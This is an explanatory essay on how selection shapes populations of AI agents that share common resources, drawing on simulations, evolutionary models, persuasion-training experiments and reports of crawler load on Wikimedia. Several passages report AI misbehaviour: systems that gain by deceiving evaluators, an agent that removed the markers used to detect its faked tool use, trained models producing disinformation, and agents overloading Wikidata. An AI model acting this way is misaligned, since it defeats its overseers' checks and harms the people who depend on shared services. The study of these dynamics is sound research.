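| A crash leaves small, separate groups, some with only producers | Producers recover | Moreno-Fenoll and colleagues |
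| A self-sufficient type competes with both, and sharing is mostly local | All three persist, in cycles | Inglis and colleagues, with three strains |

Some of these conditions would be easy to check for a resource that AI agents share, such as an archive. The operator can see from the archive's logs who writes and who reads. The share of an agent's reads that go to its own entries roughly measures how much of the benefit a contributor keeps. The operator could compare this with the time and computing it takes to write an entry, in one trial with few contributors and another with many, because contributors may have an advantage only when they are few.

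The operator could test whether the archive is essential by switching it off for a group of assistants and measuring how much worse they do. It is harder to know in advance whether the archive could regrow, but deleting a small part of a test copy and timing its recovery would give some idea. In the example of the essential public good, halving production from 0.90 to 0.45 makes the population about a quarter smaller, but the population recovers from a small disturbance nearly six times more slowly, so recovery speed is a better warning than population size.

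Yeast experiments support this. Chen, Sanchez and colleagues (2014), in *Dynamics of a Producer-Freeloader Ecosystem on the Brink of Collapse*, followed producers and cheats for more than 100 generations and found that their joint dynamics slowed as the tipping point approached. *Rate of recovery from perturbations as a means to forecast future stability* uses yeast to test whether the speed of recovery from a disturbance can forecast stability. *Detecting the Collapse of Cooperation in Evolving Networks* gives larger swings and a tendency for each measurement to resemble the last as other signs of approaching collapse.

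None of these signs is certain to appear. *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning* gives examples from ecological models, and the 2026 review *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* cautions that slowing down and sudden collapse are less closely linked than basic theory suggests. An archive may also change too quickly to show a trend if thousands of users adopt a freeloading prompt in the same week.

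New variants are the hardest thing to check for. Inglis and colleagues started with three strains, and a fourth soon appeared. In Raj and Saini's experiment, the producers' ability to compete changed within 200 generations. A trial of today's assistants measures only the advantages they have now, so the operator would have to repeat it whenever a new model or a popular new prompt arrived.

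## What selection does to populations of AI agents in simulation

In simulations, researchers can give AI agents a shared resource and set every rule. The earliest of these simulations only recorded how the agents behaved. Later ones also let some agents or instructions spread at the expense of others. Restraint or helpfulness spread in some of the later simulations, while in others exploiters took over and ruined the resource.

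### Shared resources without selection

The best-known test is GovSim, which Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse*. Five agents, all running the same language model, fish a lake that holds up to 100 tons. Each month they decide privately how much to catch, see what the others caught, and then talk. The remaining fish double, up to the lake's limit, but the fishery collapses for good if fewer than five tons are left. The group can therefore catch 50 tons a month, or 10 each, indefinitely. Two other versions apply the same arithmetic to a pasture and a polluted river.

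Eight of the 13 models in the main comparison never kept a resource going for the full 12 months. The best model, GPT-4o, kept it going in 53 per cent of its runs. Piatti and colleagues blame most failures on agents that could not work out the long-term effects of their catches. Conversation between agents reduced overuse by 21 per cent. When a newcomer that cared only about its own profit joined four established GPT-4o agents, the survival rate dropped from 53 to 33 per cent.

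Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, repeated the fishery version with three runs per model. The fishery lasted all 12 months with GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o and the newer DeepSeek-V3, but collapsed within two months with the nine other models. The GPT-4o-mini agents each took 20 tons in the first month, an equal share of the whole lake, which left nothing to catch. They fished sustainably all year when the instructions warned them what would happen if everyone took too much. When one GPT-4o-mini agent shared the lake with four DeepSeek-V3 agents, it overfished at first but cut back after the others objected, and the fishery survived. With three GPT-4o-mini agents and two DeepSeek-V3 agents, the fishery collapsed almost at once.

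These agents overfished by mistake, since each ended up with 20 tons when it could have had 120. Such mistakes should become rarer as models improve. Van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, found that models trained to reason did better than general-purpose models of similar size. A more recent variant lets the agents write laws and vote on them, and includes a lake too poor to support all five agents. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) reports that the agents readily draft laws to remove members but almost never pass those laws.

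GovSim shows how agents behave, but not which kind would spread, because nobody copies the successful ones or drops the rest.

### A gift game with survivors

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, added selection to a simpler game. Twelve agents start with 10 units each and meet in pairs that never repeat. One agent in each pair may give away some of its units, and the other receives twice as many. The donor sees how much the recipient gave last time, how much that recipient's partner had given before that, and so on for up to three rounds. After 12 rounds, the richer half survive. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and write their own, and the process runs for ten generations.

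Each run used the same model throughout, so these generations are rounds of copying rather than successive releases. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became much more generous and ended up richer in three of five runs. GPT-4o agents became slightly poorer over the generations in all five runs, and several groups of Gemini 1.5 Flash agents improved for a while before cooperation crashed. Initial generosity may have mattered, since the first generation gave away 50 to 54 per cent of its units in the successful Claude runs, compared with 44 and 47 per cent in the two failures.

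Selection may not have caused most of this change in generosity. New Claude agents often wrote more generous strategies than the survivors whose advice they had read, and new GPT-4o agents wrote less generous ones. A steady bias in new variants can change a population by itself, as it did in the food-web simulations where most mutations made predators less greedy. Vallinder and Hughes did not properly test whether this happened among their agents.

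### Five hundred users and three games

Willis and colleagues studied selection in much larger populations. They asked three small, inexpensive models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini) to write strategies, first in words and then as computer code. In half of the instructions they asked for a "collective" strategy, or used a synonym such as "altruistic", and in the other half they asked for a "selfish" one or similar. The models wrote 9,216 strategies, 512 for each combination of model, instruction and game. A strategy stays fixed once written, but it can respond to events in the game. The only information it receives is how many other players held back in the previous round, not which ones.

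The simulation has 512 users, each with a model and an instruction. Each user's assistant plays strategies drawn at random from the set for that model and instruction. In every generation, each user takes part in four games with randomly chosen groups, then looks at one other user's earnings and may copy that user's model and instruction. Occasionally a user switches at random. Willis and colleagues ran this for 2,000 generations, 100 times for each game and group size, and averaged the results from the last 100 generations.

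The three games were the common-pool game, the public-goods game, and a game in which each player either keeps one unit or gives it up to help prevent a disaster. If at least half the group give up their units, everybody receives two units.

| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common pool | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |
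| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Disaster | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |

Welfare is the group's total earnings, scaled from 0 for the worst possible result to 100 per cent for the best. In the common-pool game, 91 per cent means that a group harvested about 9.6 times its original stock over 20 rounds, and 15 per cent means about 2.4 times. The 23 per cent in the disaster game is slightly below the 24 per cent that a group of 64 scores when nobody contributes. A group scores 0 when 31 players contribute, one too few, and their units are wasted.

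### Why small groups kept their stock

Willis and colleagues suggest that group selection helped the small groups, since chance more often fills them entirely with collective users. In the common-pool game there is also a simpler reason, which follows from the rules. Suppose that players either always hold back or always exploit. Over 20 rounds in a group of four, a player would earn:

| Exploiters among the other three | If the player holds back | If the player exploits |
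|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 46 |
| 1 | 23 | 12.5 |
| 2 | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| 3 | 3.1 | 4 |

A lone exploiter in a group gains, but a second earns only about half what it would have earned by holding back. If groups form at random, restrained players therefore earn more on average whenever exploiters make up between about 16 and 86 per cent of the population. The population should settle at about 16 per cent exploiters, for much the same reason that yeast producers and cheats coexist.

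This depends on whom the users copy. If they copied only members of their own group, they would still drift towards collapse, because an exploiter always earns more than the rest of its group. The simulated users compare themselves with someone from the whole population, who has usually played in other groups, so they can see that users in restrained groups are doing better.

In groups of 64, where one player's harvest hardly matters, a player does better over 20 rounds by exploiting, no matter how many others do. Comparing across groups does not help restraint when the groups are nearly alike and exploiters do better in all of them.

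One of the checks by Willis and colleagues fits this explanation. They had each user play 16 games per generation instead of four, which averages out the luck of landing in a good group. If restraint had depended on that luck, it should have declined. In the common-pool game with groups of four, the share of collective users fell only from 56 to 54 per cent, and welfare from 91 to 90 per cent.

Keeping groups small helped less in the disaster game, perhaps because a contribution leaves the contributor better off only when it is the one that reaches the threshold. The contributor gives up 1 to gain 2, so contributing is worthwhile on average only if the chance of being decisive is above 50 per cent. If the others choose independently, that chance is at most 44 per cent in a group of four and about 10 per cent in a group of 64.

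### The instruction is not the behaviour

The share of collective users is a poor measure of restraint. A user with earnings πᵢ copies a peer with earnings πⱼ with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β(πⱼ − πᵢ))),

where both earnings are on a scale from 0 to 1 and β is the strength of selection. The main experiments set β at 1. A user then copies an equally successful peer half the time. Even if the peer has earned the maximum and the user the minimum, the probability is only 73 per cent, and in the opposite case it is still 27 per cent. If users ignored earnings completely, about half of them would be collective on average. The 56 per cent in the common-pool game is therefore weak evidence that selection favours the collective instruction.

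When Willis and colleagues raised β to 4, the share of collective users in those groups of four fell to 12 per cent, but welfare rose to 94 per cent. By then 87 per cent of users were running Gemini with a selfish instruction. Gemini's selfish strategies conserve the stock well in small groups, so selection had favoured restrained behaviour despite the selfish instruction. In groups of 64, the same change cut common-pool welfare from 15 to 8 per cent.

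Gemini's advantage did not hold in large groups. In the common-pool game, a group of 64 all using Gemini's collective strategies reached only about half of the possible welfare, whereas Claude's and GPT's collective strategies did well at every group size if everyone used them. A developer who tested only small groups could therefore choose the wrong model for a busy service. In the same game, when the prompt used the word "collective", all three models wrote strategies closer to their selfish ones than to the ones they wrote when asked to be altruistic, benevolent or prosocial.

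Willis and colleagues present their results as a sign of risk rather than a forecast. Their players have only two options and cannot communicate, and their users care only about earnings, with no brand loyalty or cost of switching. Each game also starts with a full stock, so a group that ruins its resource gets a new one in the next game, and the number of users never falls. In Kerr's experiment with phages, by contrast, a population that killed all its bacteria could die out.

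More capable models may not solve the problem in large groups, even though they did better in GovSim. The GPT-4o-mini agents that emptied the lake made themselves poorer, so agents that reasoned better had a motive to stop. An exploiter in a group of 64 makes itself richer, so better reasoning would only make the benefit of exploiting clearer. Capable agents might still agree on limits if they could talk and enforce them, but these games don't allow that.

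### A society in which selfish agents did badly

Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Are We Moral?*, found nearly the opposite. Their agents run on GPT-5-mini and live in a simulated hunter-gatherer society, where they collect plants, hunt, share food, talk, rob, fight and have children. Each run starts with two agents of each of four types. Selfish agents care only about themselves, and kin-focused agents care only about their families. Reciprocal agents help those who show similar concern for others, and universal agents help everyone. Children inherit their parents' type.

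A type survived a run if any of its members were alive at step 80:

| Setting | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plenty of food, types visible | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Scarce food | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Less time to talk | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Types hidden | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Selfish agents survived in four of the 20 runs, fewer than any other type. However, they tied with reciprocal agents when food was plentiful and did better than kin-focused agents when food was scarce or talk was limited. Most settings had four runs, so a difference of one run means little, and the overall total is better evidence than the result in any one setting.

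Part of the result follows from how Zhou and colleagues defined selfishness. Completely selfish agents would have no reason to reproduce, so the researchers made their selfish agents want children but not care for them. Newborns have very little health and usually need food from a parent to survive. Kin-focused agents, which feed their children and treat outsiders as means to an end, are closer to what Hendrycks calls selfish. They survived most often when food was plentiful, and did best in most runs when the team repeated that setting with two other models.

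Other differences from the work of Willis and colleagues also favoured helpful agents. Hunting is safer and more successful in a group, and agents can refuse to hunt with anyone they distrust. In most settings, agents could see each other's types. When types were hidden, agents could still remember who had robbed or helped them, and selfish agents died out in all four runs. In the common-pool game, a player sees only a total, so it cannot refuse to deal with an exploiter. It can retaliate only by exploiting the stock too, which hurts everyone.

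Families also keep help among agents of the same type, which is assortment in Hamilton's sense. Exploiters can also endanger one another. When food was scarce, some selfish agents killed other selfish agents they saw as rivals. Two assistants that overload the same service don't remove each other like this.

The study is better evidence about helping than about restraint. Its selfish agents failed mainly because they neglected their young, had few partners and got into fights. Zhou and colleagues did not compare how heavily each type used the plants and animals, or test whether a greedy type could use them up and die out along with the others.

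### Programs that evolve their own way of copying

In both of these simulations the researchers decided how copying works, but *Tapes Together Strong* (Jha, Cicala and colleagues, 2026) lets copying evolve. It begins with 16,384 strings of 32 random bytes. In each round the computer pairs the strings, joins each pair end to end, and runs both as programs. Each program receives 24 units of energy per round and uses one per instruction. No built-in command makes copies, so a program can reproduce only by writing its own code over its partner's. An instruction called STEAL takes energy from the partner, but a fifth of that energy is lost. The program with more energy runs faster.

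Self-copying programs soon appeared, and stealing stayed rare even though the programs met at random and had no memory of past encounters. This is surprising, because random mixing favoured the aggressive mice in Maynard Smith's haystack model and the rapacious phages in Kerr's experiment.

To find out why, Jha and colleagues built a simpler model in which every agent either cooperates or steals. Two cooperators gain 2 units of energy each. A thief gains 3.5 from a cooperator, who loses 2, and two thieves lose half a unit each. Thieves took over when the agents' energy after an encounter determined which of them copied itself, because a thief could turn stolen energy into a copy at once. Cooperators took over when the agents' energy before the encounter was used instead. The theft then came too late to affect that copy, and thieves that met one another ran down their energy for later encounters.

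The same agents with the same payoffs can therefore evolve in opposite directions depending on when their performance is measured. Users who copy whichever assistant did best on the latest job resemble the first case. A customer who awards a contract based on the supplier's earlier record is closer to the second, because cheating on a job cannot help the supplier win that job. The users that Willis and colleagues simulated copy based on the games they have just played, so exploiters benefit immediately.

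"Cooperative" here means only that a program does not steal energy. Even a cooperative program reproduces by destroying its partner's code. Random mixing stopped working when some locations supplied much more energy than others. The mixed populations then declined into simple programs with little energy, while programs that interacted only with neighbours kept more energy and evolved more complex code.

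### When all copies face the same judgement

A lineage can also suffer if people sometimes reward good conduct and sometimes only results. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) analyses this mathematically and with small neural networks. In each generation, every copy of an agent either completes a task or obeys a rule that conflicts with it. The environment then rewards one of the two choices, the same one for all copies. Copies that made that choice each produce m new copies, and the rest disappear.

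Suppose that the task wins in 80 per cent of generations. A lineage whose copies always pursue the task dies out the first time the rule wins, which on average happens in the fifth generation. If a share f pursues the task, the lineage's long-run growth factor per generation is

m × f^0.8 × (1 − f)^0.2,

which is highest when f is 0.8. If m is 2, such a lineage grows by 21 per cent per generation. At f = 0.95 it grows by only 5 per cent, and at f = 0.99 it shrinks by 21 per cent.

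Diversity helps a lineage here because all its copies face the same judgement. If a separate customer judged each copy, 80 per cent of the copies that pursued the task would succeed in every generation, and a lineage that always pursued it would grow fastest. The model contains no shared resource, but the same reasoning applies to one. An operator that occasionally bans every assistant above a request limit could eliminate, in a day, a lineage whose copies all exceed it. If each office instead judged its own assistant's answers, that lineage would lose only a few copies at a time.

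In a test environment that rewards only finished tasks, the agent that always pursues the task wins. Brennan and colleagues also show that such an environment can undo what an agent has learned from people. Longer experience with people takes proportionally longer to undo, unless the agent's memory is limited.

### Who divides the resource

Splitting a resource into local pools does not guarantee cooperation. In *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (Oin, Zou and Wang, 2026), simulated players share pools with their neighbours on a network and copy one another by the same kind of rule as the users in the 512-user simulation. Cooperators contribute to the pools, which grow and are then divided among their members. Cooperation fell almost to zero when every member received an equal share. About half the players cooperated when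 shares were proportional to contributions, but wealth became very unequal.

The team then trained an AI planner to choose the shares. It could not tell players what to do, but it raised cooperation to nearly 100 per cent on one type of network, with much less inequality. It based the shares on how much each pool held and how well connected the pool's members were. The players were simple simulated agents rather than language models, but the copying rule alone did not determine the outcome.

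### How close the simulations come to real use

| Feature | Effect in the simulations | In real use |
|---|---|---|
| How many share a pool | Restraint lasts in the common-pool game with 4 players and fails with 64 | A public service may have thousands of users, and an office account only a few |
| Whether agents can recognise one another | Helpful agents can avoid selfish ones | Operators can often identify accounts, but one user's assistant rarely sees what another takes |
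| When copying takes place | Judging by the latest gain favours theft, and judging by earlier energy favours cooperation | Both happen |
| Whether all copies face one judgement | A single ban can end a uniform lineage | Customers usually judge separately, while developers and operators can act on all copies at once |
| How the resource is divided | Equal shares discourage contributions, and better rules restore them | Operators already set quotas and prices |

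Group size and whether agents can recognise one another probably matter most. The anonymous groups of 64 resemble the users of a free public service, such as the crawlers that many companies send to a website, and the poor results of Willis and colleagues deserve to be taken seriously in such settings. A team of agents that work together daily and keep records of one another is closer to the society of Zhou and colleagues. An agent with a bad reputation can lose its partners in such a team, though this does not stop the whole team from overusing a resource that belongs to outsiders.

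A paid service fits neither case well, because whoever pays for an assistant's requests has a reason to limit them.

None of these simulations directly tests the central question of whether a greedy lineage of AI agents ruins its resource before it can spread. GovSim has no selection, although a ruined resource stays ruined. The 512-user simulation does include selection, but it refills the stock before every game. A direct test would give separate groups of language-model agents their own lasting resources, let users copy agents between groups, and vary the delay before copying. Kerr's team did much the same with phages and bacteria in 2006.

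## What the people and markets that choose AI systems reward

In the simulations, researchers wrote the rule that decided which agents spread. Outside them, developers, customers and audiences set the rule by choosing systems that do well on whatever they measure. If a system scores better by taking more of a shared resource, they select for overuse without meaning to, no matter how tightly they control copying.

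### A tree of possible programs

In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, the neuroscientist Kenneth Harris models AI systems that design their successors. People decide how much computing power each system's successors receive, and that allocation is the system's fitness.

Standard models of evolution assume small, random and roughly reversible mutations. An AI that redesigns itself could produce something quite unlike its parent in a single step, so Harris uses a tree instead. Each program sits at a fork, the branches lead to the programs it might design, and no branch leads back. If yₘ is the amount of program m now running, the amount of program n in the next generation is

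yₙ(next) = Σ Qₙₘ fₘ yₘ.

Here fₘ is the fitness of m, Qₙₘ is the chance that m designs n, and the sum runs over all programs m. People control f, but Q depends only on how the programs work.

A program can win a large allocation and still design poor successors. Harris therefore judges a program by its "lineage exponent", the average factor by which its line of descendants grows per generation in the long run. If the lineage has size Z(t) after t generations, the exponent is the limit of Z(t)^(1/t) as t grows.

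Suppose that people like design A and triple its allocation in the first generation, but its code is hard to improve, so its lineage then grows by a factor of only 1.5 per generation. Design B gets no increase at first, but its lineage then doubles every generation. After one generation A's lineage is three times as large as B's. B's lineage overtakes it in the fifth generation and makes up about 99 per cent of the total by the twentieth. In the long run, only the growth factors determine which lineage dominates. The greedy strains on Rauch's grid had a similar early lead.

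### When fitness rises and when it doesn't

The British statistician Ronald Fisher showed in 1930 that, without mutation, selection always raises average fitness as long as individuals differ in it. Harris shows that this guarantee fails for self-designing AIs. The simplest counterexample is a chain in which every program designs exactly one successor and each successor is slightly worse than the last. People cannot select against the decline because they have no alternative to fund. An AI might design a worse successor because a temporary loss could be a necessary step towards a later gain.

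Harris proves that fitness approaches the highest reachable value under two conditions. Fitness must have a ceiling, and every program must have at least some fixed chance, say one in 20, of producing a "locked" copy of itself, which then produces only identical copies. The locked copies preserve the best designs found so far, and the fittest of them gradually outgrow everything else. Hintze's frozen replicators did something similar by accident. A developer who keeps an old model to fall back on has part of this protection.

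A weaker condition is that, on average, at least one successor in 20 is as fit as its parent. This guarantees only that long-run growth is at least a twentieth of the maximum. If the best program doubles every generation, that minimum is a growth factor of 0.1, so the population could shrink to a tenth of its size each generation and soon vanish. If fitness has no ceiling, useless programs can keep reappearing in large numbers even with locked copies, because each much fitter new design may outgrow all earlier locked copies and then have many useless offspring.

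Even at its maximum, fitness reflects only what people reward. Harris treats a program's usefulness as a separate quantity that fitness predicts imperfectly. A population with nearly perfect fitness could still be terrible to have if a single bad program were enough to cause a catastrophe.

### Why deception spreads if it pays

To study deception, Harris splits fitness into two parts:

fitness = contribution from real ability + contribution from deceiving evaluators.

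He assumes that the two parts evolve independently, so a deceptive system is neither better nor worse at designing able successors. Total fitness is then highest when each part is at its maximum, and under the two conditions above, the population approaches that point.

For example, suppose that an honest system earns one unit of computing power per generation, while an equally able system that makes its results look better than they are earns 1.2. If deceptive systems start as 1 per cent of the population, they become a majority after 26 generations and 99 per cent after 51. This can happen even if the evaluators never want deception, as long as they reward it slightly more than honesty.

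The assumption of independence matters because, if evaluators caught deceivers often enough and cut their allocation, deception would reduce fitness and selection would remove it. Harris suggests basing fitness on automated tests rather than human judgement, so there is no human evaluator to deceive. He accepts that systems could still find ways to score well without doing the job.

An automated test would do less to prevent overuse. A test of how fast assistants finish their work is objective, but an assistant that floods a shared service may finish first. Overuse can therefore replace deception in Harris's model, but only to an extent, because the model assumes that a program's fitness doesn't depend on what else is running, whereas exploiters in a commons reduce one another's income. The model also leaves out communication between AIs, rivalry between lineages, and the merging of code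 from several systems. It can show which traits a criterion favours, but not what happens to a shared stock as those traits spread.

### Variation with a direction

Harris puts no restriction on how programs design their successors. In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao ask how much faster a population adapts when its members aim their changes at a target.

Their individuals choose between two actions, only one of which succeeds in each generation. As with the lineages that Brennan and colleagues studied, growth is fastest when the share choosing each action matches how often it succeeds. Lo and Zhao raise the first action's success rate from 40 to 60 per cent, at a time when only one individual in 10,000 already behaves in the way that suits the new conditions. They then count the generations until the population has made up 99 per cent of the growth it is losing:

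| How the population changes | Generations needed |
|---|---|
| Selection alone | 145 |
| Selection and inherited learning, which closes a tenth of the remaining gap each generation | 22 |
| The same, plus one trial variant per generation | 6.2 |
| The same, plus ten trial variants per generation | 3.9 |

Selection alone is slow mainly because a rare type takes a long time to become common. It also can't supply a behaviour that nobody has to begin with, though learning and search can. Restraint faces this obstacle in animals, but an AI developer can put a request limit into every copy of the next version without waiting for a rare frugal variant to spread, and can remove the limit just as quickly.

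The speed is useful only if the target is right. Suppose the evaluator in this example mistakenly aims for 50 per cent instead of 60. The learning agents settle at 50 within a few generations. According to the model's formula, the few individuals already at 60 then outgrow them by about 2 per cent a generation, so they need roughly 450 generations to become half of the population. A smaller mistake in the criterion can last much longer. If the evaluator aims for 55, the individuals at 60 have an advantage of only half a per cent and need about 1,800 generations.

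The figures come from a very simple model in which every trial variant moves at least slightly towards the evaluator's target. Lo and Zhao also give a real example of a faulty criterion. An agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine was supposed to stop pretending to have used software tools, but it got a perfect score by removing the markers researchers used to detect the pretence.

### Training for sales, votes and attention

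In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested what happens when the selection criterion is success with an audience. They trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. For each task they used 1,024 real product descriptions, biographies or articles for training and another 1,024 for testing.

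El and Zou had a model write competing messages about the same product, candidate or story. Twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o mini, gave their thoughts and chose the message they preferred. The model was then trained on only the winning message. In a second version of the training, it also learned to predict what the simulated people had thought. GPT-4o then checked the messages for false or harmful content. The models were instructed to stay truthful throughout.

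These are the results for the second version:

| Task and model | Contests won against the untrained model | Harm measured | Messages with it, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
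| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The false statements were often small. One trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description did not mention the material. Another reported 80 deaths in a bombing when the article said at least 78. El and Zou also found that populist language in the campaign statements and encouragement of unsafe behaviour in the posts increased in both models.

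Qwen's social media posts provide the clearest evidence, since disinformation nearly tripled and the three repeated checks agreed closely. The sales result for Llama is much weaker, because two of GPT-4o's three checks of the pitches found exactly the same rate before and after training. Llama's social media posts became both more accurate and more popular, so success with an audience does not always require falsehood.

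El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, income and similar facts, without life stories. Misrepresentation and populism rose again, by an average of 18 and 19 per cent respectively. Disinformation in elections did not change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. The behaviour that competition rewards therefore depends partly on the audience.

The gain in sales carried over to real people. In 925 comparisons, human participants preferred the trained Llama's pitch 520 times, or 56 per cent. But they were choosing between descriptions and did not have to use the product. A real customer who receives a case made of a different material from the one described may leave a bad review, and the training included no such penalty.

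The experiment selected among messages from one model, and no rival lineages competed for users. It also included no resource that could run out. Buyers' trust in product descriptions might be such a resource, because each false pitch may make them more suspicious of every seller, but El and Zou did not measure this effect.

### Who pays for the crawlers

Wikipedia is a clearer example of a resource under strain. Wikimedia Foundation's *Bot traffic at Wikimedia* reports that bandwidth use at the foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia, has risen 50 per cent since January 2024, largely because of bots. The crawlers also request pages from the foundation's bug tracker and code-review system. According to The Signpost (2025), a newspaper for Wikipedia's volunteers, the foundation says that 65 per cent of its most expensive traffic comes from bots.

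Bots are expensive to serve because they also request pages that almost nobody visits. The foundation keeps copies of popular pages in data centres around the world, which can serve most readers cheaply, but its main data centres have to supply the rarely visited pages.

The foundation and its donors paid for this, and the foundation's staff spent time on bots that they could have spent on readers. The companies that ran the crawlers got the material they wanted and seem to have lost nothing. They did not need to crawl so heavily, because Wikipedia offers its contents as bulk downloads, as the programmer Willison (2025) points out. Heavy crawling is therefore less likely to have given a company much advantage over a careful rival, and may only have saved it the work of writing a better crawler.

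According to *Wikimedia Foundation strikes deals with Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity*, these five companies pay, on secret terms, for access that is faster than scraping and allows larger volumes. The deals shift part of the cost to the companies that cause it and give them a reason to stop scraping, but they do not restrain anyone who has not signed.

In October 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation said it had found unauthorised activity by OpenAI's agents (Europa Press, *Wikimedia denuncia actividad no autorizada de agentes de OpenAI*, 2026). According to InternetUA's *Wikimedia звинуватила AI-агентів OpenAI у мільйонах запитів до своїх платформ* (2026), the agents made millions of automated requests, crawled millions of pages and sent hundreds of thousands of queries to the service that searches Wikidata, the foundation's database of facts. The foundation thinks this may have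 contributed to a partial failure of that service in May.

The failure hurt the people who needed Wikidata that day, while OpenAI got some bad publicity months later. Selena Deckelmann, the Wikimedia Foundation's chief product and technology officer, wants AI companies to take responsibility for what their agents do. According to TechSpot's *Wikipedia says rogue AI agents from OpenAI edited its private wikis*, she also wants website owners to be able to identify such agents easily and choose how to deal with them. If owners can't identify the agents, they can't charge or block the right company.

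Blocking all bots also harms people who benefit from automated access. Tori Noble argues on Techdirt that the kind of automated access that AI bots use also lets the Internet Archive preserve old websites, helps journalists and researchers investigate discrimination, and finds shoppers the best prices. She accepts that AI bots can slow sites down or take them offline. Fines Schlumberger (2026), in *L’enclosure des communs numériques sous la pression de l’IA*, compares what is happening to online archives, encyclopedias and software collections with enclosure, the fencing-off of common land.

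AI can also weaken a commons without overloading it. *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026) describes a University of Washington study which found that Google's AI summaries had cut visits to Wikipedia from search by about 5 per cent. Google disputes the measure. Wikipedia recruits its editors and donors from its readers, so fewer visits could eventually shrink the public good that the summaries draw on.

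All this is good evidence of overuse, but it doesn't show that selection favoured the overusers. That would require evidence that heavier crawlers led to more successful AI products, or that developers copied the crawlers that took the most. The published accounts don't cover either. OpenAI's agents may have sent millions of requests because of their task, without anyone having preferred them to agents that sent fewer.

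### A quota on scientific papers

An operator can also set quotas. Suppose a preprint server, where scientists post papers before formal review, is receiving many thin papers produced with AI. Its operator could limit each person to two papers a month.

Much of the burden of thin papers falls on the moderators who check them and on readers who have to find the good papers among the rest. Without a limit, an author who uses AI to produce ten thin papers takes up ten times as much of the moderators' time as an author with one careful paper, and both wait in the same queue. The author with ten papers does lose out under the quota, which allows only two.

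But it limits how many papers each person can submit, not the total. If 5,000 people submit two papers each, the server receives 10,000. Newcomers can add to the total, and members of a research group may be able to take turns submitting. The same would happen on an online service that gave each account a quota but let the number of accounts grow.

The total number of submissions is also a poor measure of whether the quota works. Even if submissions keep rising, they might have risen faster without it. A stable total could hide an improvement if careful authors have replaced some of the people who submitted thin papers in bulk.

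Selection is a little easier to imagine here than with crawlers. If universities hire researchers by counting papers, researchers who use AI to write more papers will get more of the jobs, and their colleagues will copy their methods. A rise in submissions would fit this explanation, but submissions would also rise if AI had simply made writing easier for everybody.

### Hens chosen by the cage

When a criterion rewards individuals for harming their neighbours, people can try judging the group instead. Wade did this with beetle colonies. Muir (1996), in *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, later did it with laying hens, which often peck and kill one another in shared cages.

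Muir began with White Leghorns in 1982. He housed each cock's daughters together in one cage, and kept or rejected the whole family according to how the cage performed. For comparison, he housed an unselected line of hens in individual cages.

| Hens in shared cages | Second generation | Sixth generation |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths in a year | 68% | 8.8% |
| Average days survived | 169 | 348 |
| Chance that a living hen lays on a given day | 52% | 68% |
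| Eggs per hen housed | 91 | 237 |

By the sixth generation, the selected hens survived in groups about as well as unselected hens kept alone, of which 9.1 per cent died. Most of the improvement had come by the third generation. Muir thought selection might have made trimming the birds' beaks unnecessary.

About three fifths of the extra eggs came from hens living longer, and the rest from hens laying more often. A breeder who picked the best individual layers might have chosen some that did well by driving their neighbours from the food. Muir counted the eggs of the whole cage, so a family's aggression lowered its own count.

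The hens in each cage were sisters or half-sisters, so their relatedness (Hamilton's r) was high, which gave group selection an unusual advantage. *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Craig and Muir, 1996), a companion paper on the birds' behaviour, therefore describes the method as selection on the group performance of a bird's relatives. If the hens had been unrelated, the cages would have differed less from one another and the response to selection would probably have been slower.

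### Judging AI agents by the group

AI developers can make groups more uniform than any breeder can. If every agent in a test group is a copy of the same model with the same instructions, r is 1 and all the variation lies between groups. An agent then cannot score well by lowering the score of a different kind of agent in its own group.

The common-pool game shows why uniform groups matter. In a group of four, a lone exploiter lowers the group's total over 20 rounds from 160 to about 115, a loss that anyone comparing whole groups would notice. In a group of 64, a lone exploiter leaves the total almost unchanged at about 2,560, so selection on mixed groups would hardly penalise the exploiter. But 64 copies of the exploiter take the whole stock of 256 in the first round and get nothing afterwards, so they collect only a tenth of what 64 restrained copies do.

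The test also has to include the resource that people want to protect. Muir's hens harmed only hens in their own cage. If a company ranked teams of agents by how much work they finished, and the teams all used free websites outside the company, the ranking would favour teams that cooperate well in overloading those websites. A model that holds back among its own copies may also behave differently among other models, so developers would need to test it in mixed groups too.

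Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, extends Price's equation to companies that employ both people and AI agents. The change in average performance is then the sum of four parts:

- selection between groups, such as teams or whole firms;
- selection among the people within each group;
- selection among the AI agents within each group;
- the effects of people and AI agents on one another's success.

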